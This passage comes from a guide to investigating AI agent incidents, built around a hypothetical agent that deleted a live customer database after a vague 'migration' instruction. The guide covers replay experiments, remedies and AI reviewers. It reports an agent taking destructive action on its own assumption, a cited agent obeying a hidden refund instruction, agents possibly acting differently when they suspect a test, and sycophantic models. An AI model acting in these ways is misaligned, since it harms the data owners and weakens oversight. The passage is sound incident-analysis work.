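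The framework contains very little about management. In their introduction, Ezell and colleagues describe an aviation scheme with separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision. They also describe a chain of causes that begins with organisational practices. But none of their three categories covers management decisions, and their list of records includes no budgets, staffing plans or approvals to deploy. An investigator who followed the framework closely could identify the agent's excessive permissions without asking who granted them.

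Trout and colleagues adopt the three categories but add organisational decisions, which they say matter "as much as the technical analysis". They suggest asking whether the deployer used the system for something it was not designed to do, ignored warnings from testing, or let staff come to rely on it too heavily, and whether people had a working way to escalate a problem. At the database company, these questions would lead investigators to the managers who set the engineer's workload and accepted a weekly report that measured only whether approvals were on time.

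Neither publication tests whether investigators who use its categories find more causes. The categories are still a useful check on a team that has looked in only one place. If the company's draft report lists six faults in the agent and none in its deployment, the investigators should go back to the approval rules and staffing records.

### Step 6: replay the agent

An agent that deletes data after a vague instruction might have done the same after a clearer one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a transcript alone cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. They recommend restoring the agent to an earlier point, changing one thing in what it sees and letting it continue.

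AI models have a poor record of finding the cause of a failure by reading alone. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), the best accuracy on one widely used test of naming the responsible step was about 14%. The paper gives the example of a customer-service agent that obeys a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent makes the decision one step before it issues the money, but the later step is the obvious one to blame.

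The database company builds an isolated copy of its systems with invented customer records. It restores the agent to the moment it received the manager's instruction and runs the task 60 times without changing anything. It runs the task another 60 times with an instruction that names the databases to remove, and 60 more with the original instruction but without the agent's permission to delete live databases. The copy approves every plan automatically, so the replays measure the agent's part in the deletion and not the engineer's.

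| Version | Runs ending in deletion | Observed rate | Plausible true rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 18 of 60 | 30% | About 20% to 43% |
| Clearer instruction | 6 of 60 | 10% | About 5% to 20% |
| Narrower permissions | 0 of 60 | 0% | Up to about 5% |

The unchanged runs are essential. The agent avoided the deletion in 70% of them, so a single clean run after a repair would mean very little. Even five clean runs in a row would happen about 17% of the time if the repair did nothing:

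0.70⁵ ≈ 0.17

The clearer instruction probably did help, because a gap as large as 18 to 6 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. If it never caused a deletion that the original wording would have avoided, it would have prevented about two thirds of the deletions:

1 − (0.10 / 0.30) ≈ 67%

With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 86%. The result makes it more likely than not that better wording would have saved the database on the evening of the incident, but doesn't prove it.

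The 0 in 60 result does not show that deletion is impossible. As with any short record without accidents, the true rate p could still be as high as about 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%

To bring that limit down to 1%, the company would need about 300 runs without a deletion. The database itself rejects the command, which is another reason to trust the permissions. But the agent might still destroy the records another way, such as by overwriting them or finding another account. The investigators should therefore count attempts as well as deletions. If the agent still tried to delete the database in 17 of the 60 runs, the permissions prevented the harm without changing the agent's behaviour.

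These rates apply only to this task, which the company chose because it had gone wrong, so they can't replace the earlier figure of 2% for how often the agent chooses a destructive command across all its work. The investigators should decide which changes to test, and how many runs to do, before seeing any results. If they try twenty useless changes and judge each at the usual 5% threshold, they can expect one to look helpful by chance.

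### What else a replay can change

Investigators can also alter the history that the agent reads. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to do this:

- repair an earlier error
- attribute the same text to a different source
- replace the history with neutral text of the same length
- insert an error that was not there

A model's response to a claim can depend heavily on who appears to have made it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when researchers changed only its apparent source. At the database company, the investigators could test whether the agent trusted the word "migration" more because it came from a manager.

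For another comparison, Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators send the same prompts to the model without the scaffolding, the code that the customer built around it. If the bare model also proposes deleting the database, the supplier has reason to examine the model. If it responds with a question about which databases are still in use, the fault may lie in the scaffolding.

### When a replay can mislead

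A restored environment may differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment, restored several copies of each, and compared how the copies and the original run continued. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

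The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original. Investigators can't rely on copies agreeing with one another, because they may all share the same fault. Before its replays, the database company should run the recorded commands in its copy and compare every result with the log.

The experiment didn't include a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change an agent's decisions. The task's final result was the same in every case, so investigators who compared only final results would have thought the restored copies were perfect.

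Investigators cannot replay some incidents properly. OpenAI had withdrawn its research model before METR's investigators arrived, and a supplier may have retired the version an ordinary customer was using. Running a newer version can show whether the danger remains, but not why the old version acted as it did. With models that run on a supplier's servers, even the same version and settings may not reproduce an earlier answer exactly, so investigators have to compare how often the behaviour occurs over many runs.

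The agent's surroundings may have changed too. If an early mistake altered the database and investigators repair only the agent's history, the history will no longer match the database. Investigators would need to restart from before the mistake or correct both the history and the database.

An agent may also behave differently if it suspects a test. If the invented customer records look fake, the agent might take more care, which would make the observed 30% deletion rate too low, or treat the deletion as harmless, which would make it too high. The company can make the system look more real in some runs than in others, as Anthropic did when it edited the transcript of one of its security tests. The report should give both deletion rates if they differ. If the rate stays the same, the result is more trustworthy, though the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

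### Step 7: write findings that explain the act

The report can state that the engineer approved the deletion and that the agent chose it. Neither statement should be the final cause. For each act, the report should explain why it made sense at the time and what could have stopped it. A finding for the database company might read:

The agent deleted the live customer database because its name included "migration" and the agent assumed the data was left over. Its instruction did not name the databases to remove, and its account could delete any database. The engineer approved the plan after reading a one-line summary, believing that permissions protected live data. Managers had set the number of approvals without measuring how long a proper review took.

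This finding leaves out people's names but keeps their decisions, including those of managers. The report should include the evidence for each sentence and rate its strength. The replays support the statement about the instruction fairly well. The evidence for the engineer's belief about permissions comes from an interview, so investigators should look for an earlier message or training document that would explain the belief.

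Investigators should also state in the report where their search stopped and why. If the supplier would not explain how it had trained the model, they should say that they could not examine the training, because readers might otherwise assume that it played no part.

The best evidence for this step is the experiment with reports on the falling tool in London. Readers of the broader reports aimed far fewer of their proposals at the people involved, though those reports also contained more facts.

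### Step 8: rank the remedies

Applied to the deletion, the action hierarchy that hospitals use might look like this:

| Strength | Possible remedies |
|---|---|
| Strong | Withdraw the agent's right to delete live databases; make every deletion reversible for 30 days |
| Medium | Show the name and recent use of each database on the approval screen; separate deletions from routine changes |
| Weak | Write clearer instructions; add a second approver; retrain the engineer |

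The clearer instruction is in the bottom row because it depends on somebody writing it well every time, but it cut deletions by two thirds in the replays. A company can rerun an agent 60 times to compare remedies, which a hospital can't do with an operation, so it should give its own results more weight than a general ranking. It should still allow for how narrow the test was, because the new wording about migrations will not help if the next vague instruction concerns backups or billing.

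Investigators can use the earlier risk calculation to compare the remedies. On those figures, narrower permissions would cut the risk from one deletion in 2,000 tasks to one in 20,000. Clearer instructions would cut it only to one in 6,000, if they reduced destructive commands by two thirds in all the agent's work. Both together would cut it to one in 60,000, provided that neither changes how well the other works.

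### Step 9: check whether the remedies worked

Each remedy needs an owner, a deadline and a date for checking its effect. Waiting to see whether another database is deleted is a poor check. If the risk were still about one deletion per 2,000 tasks, the company would have about a 37% chance of completing 2,000 tasks without one. It would need about 6,000 tasks without a deletion to be reasonably confident that the risk had fallen.

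The company could get an answer sooner by counting near misses. Under the old permissions, one dangerous change reached the engineer in every 500 tasks, so the company would expect six in 3,000 tasks if narrowing the permissions made no difference. Seeing no more than one would be good evidence of an improvement, because a count that low would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. At forty-one approvals an evening, 3,000 tasks would take about 73 evenings.

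The company should also check for side effects. Engineers who can no longer get the agent to delete anything may start lending it their own accounts. Fewer dangerous changes would then appear in the approval queue, even though the risk might have risen.

### AI systems as reviewers and investigators

An agent's logs can be too long for people to read, so investigators may need AI assistants, as METR's did.

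In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well 13 models could diagnose failed runs in a simulated online shop's back office. The runs averaged 66 steps. Each model read a run and proposed a replacement for the action at one step. The researchers restored the run to that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They did the same with the agent's original action, to allow for failures that it would have recovered from anyway.

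The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures. There were five failures that no model repaired, and the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. One strong model did 17.1 points worse when the researchers made it intervene at the last step than when it could choose the step. The score measures whether a replacement works, and a replacement can work even if the model has not found the original cause.

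A model that is good at explaining failures may be bad at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs, but it came last of five models when it had to watch runs as they happened and decide whether to step in. A company should not give a model the engineer's approval job just because the model wrote a good incident report.

AI reviewers can also seem to find faults that they could not have seen. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) gave a model the customer's request and the final reply from simulated support cases. The model appeared to catch between 34% and 76% of four kinds of fault, but none of these faults had changed the reply, and the model flagged the fault-free versions just as often. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it separated the faulty runs from the clean ones perfectly. Blind review of people's decisions also needs successful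 cases, to show whether reviewers find fault with those just as often.

Researchers disagree about how far language models share people's hindsight and outcome bias. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, told models how everyday situations had turned out, then asked them to set the outcome aside and estimate how likely it had been. In four configurations of recent models, the estimates were slightly lower than those made without the outcome. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for incident files, which are longer and more ambiguous than short everyday stories.

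Other results are less reassuring. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which models showed much larger hindsight effects than people when judging legal responsibility. Nakayashiki also tested the lessons that models write, using 256 invented tasks. In each task, an agent chose between two tools with known success rates, and the researcher controlled whether the choice succeeded. A model wrote a lesson from the run, and a new session of the same model read it before choosing a tool for the next run.

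After the better tool had failed by chance, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead. The new session had the full record of both tools' success rates, so it could have checked the lesson. The effect varied widely across models, and six of the 11 clearly showed it. It was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent of one another.

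Nakayashiki also tried two ways of reducing the effect. Asking the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate to 7.5%. Giving it a neutral instruction that allowed it to say nothing needed to change lowered the rate to 3.1%. A company that asks an AI assistant for "the lesson" of an incident should therefore allow it to answer that there is no lesson.

Withholding the outcome from a model is probably safer than telling the model to ignore it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with disputes in which models tended to side with their user. The researchers gave each of two models the answer of a copy of itself that did not know which party was the user. The models adopted the copy's answer in 79% and 85% of cases, and favoured the user much less than when they were only told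 to be impartial. They still sometimes departed from the copy's answer in the user's favour.

The study concerned flattery, not hindsight, but an AI reviewer is easy to blind against either. The company can open a new session and provide a file that ends at the approval, and the reviewer won't hear from colleagues what happened next. Each approval needs its own session, because *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the recorded outcomes of past cases shift a model's decision on the next one.

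The AI systems that look for causes will need to know the outcome, so the company should use separate sessions for that work. It should also ask for the exact log entry behind each claim and have a person check the claims that matter.

### Who should investigate, and what a small firm can skip

Nobody who granted the agent's permissions or set the engineer's workload should lead the investigation. The team needs someone who understands the database, someone who does the engineer's job, and a contact at the supplier who can look for similar failures at other customers. After serious harm, at least one member should come from outside the company.

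Each kind of outside investigator has a weakness. The editors of public databases rarely see detailed logs. Regulators can demand these logs but, as Ezell and colleagues note, may lack the expertise to analyse them. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers arrange panels of technical specialists in advance, as they do for data breaches, and ask for a structured report before settling a major claim. These specialists would depend less on the insured company's managers. But the insurer pays only if its policy covers the loss, so it has a financial interest in what the specialists find.

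A firm with six employees can't follow all nine steps. Everyone there will know about the deletion, so the firm can skip the panel of blind reviewers or ask an engineer at another firm to judge a few anonymised approvals. If the owner has to both lead the inquiry and decide on discipline, they should state in writing, before asking any questions, what the firm will not punish.

The firm can also skip the replays if the remedy is cheap and worth having whatever they show. Withdrawing deletion rights is one example. Ten replays without a deletion would still be consistent with a true deletion rate of up to about 26%, so the firm would learn little from such a small test. A larger test may be affordable. Nakayashiki made almost 124,000 short requests to models for about $543, although an agent's run takes many requests and somebody would have to build a safe copy of the database.

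Even the smallest firm should copy the logs before they expire, hear the engineer's account and remove permissions the agent doesn't need. It should also restore a backup to make sure it works, and set a date to check that nobody has given the permissions back.
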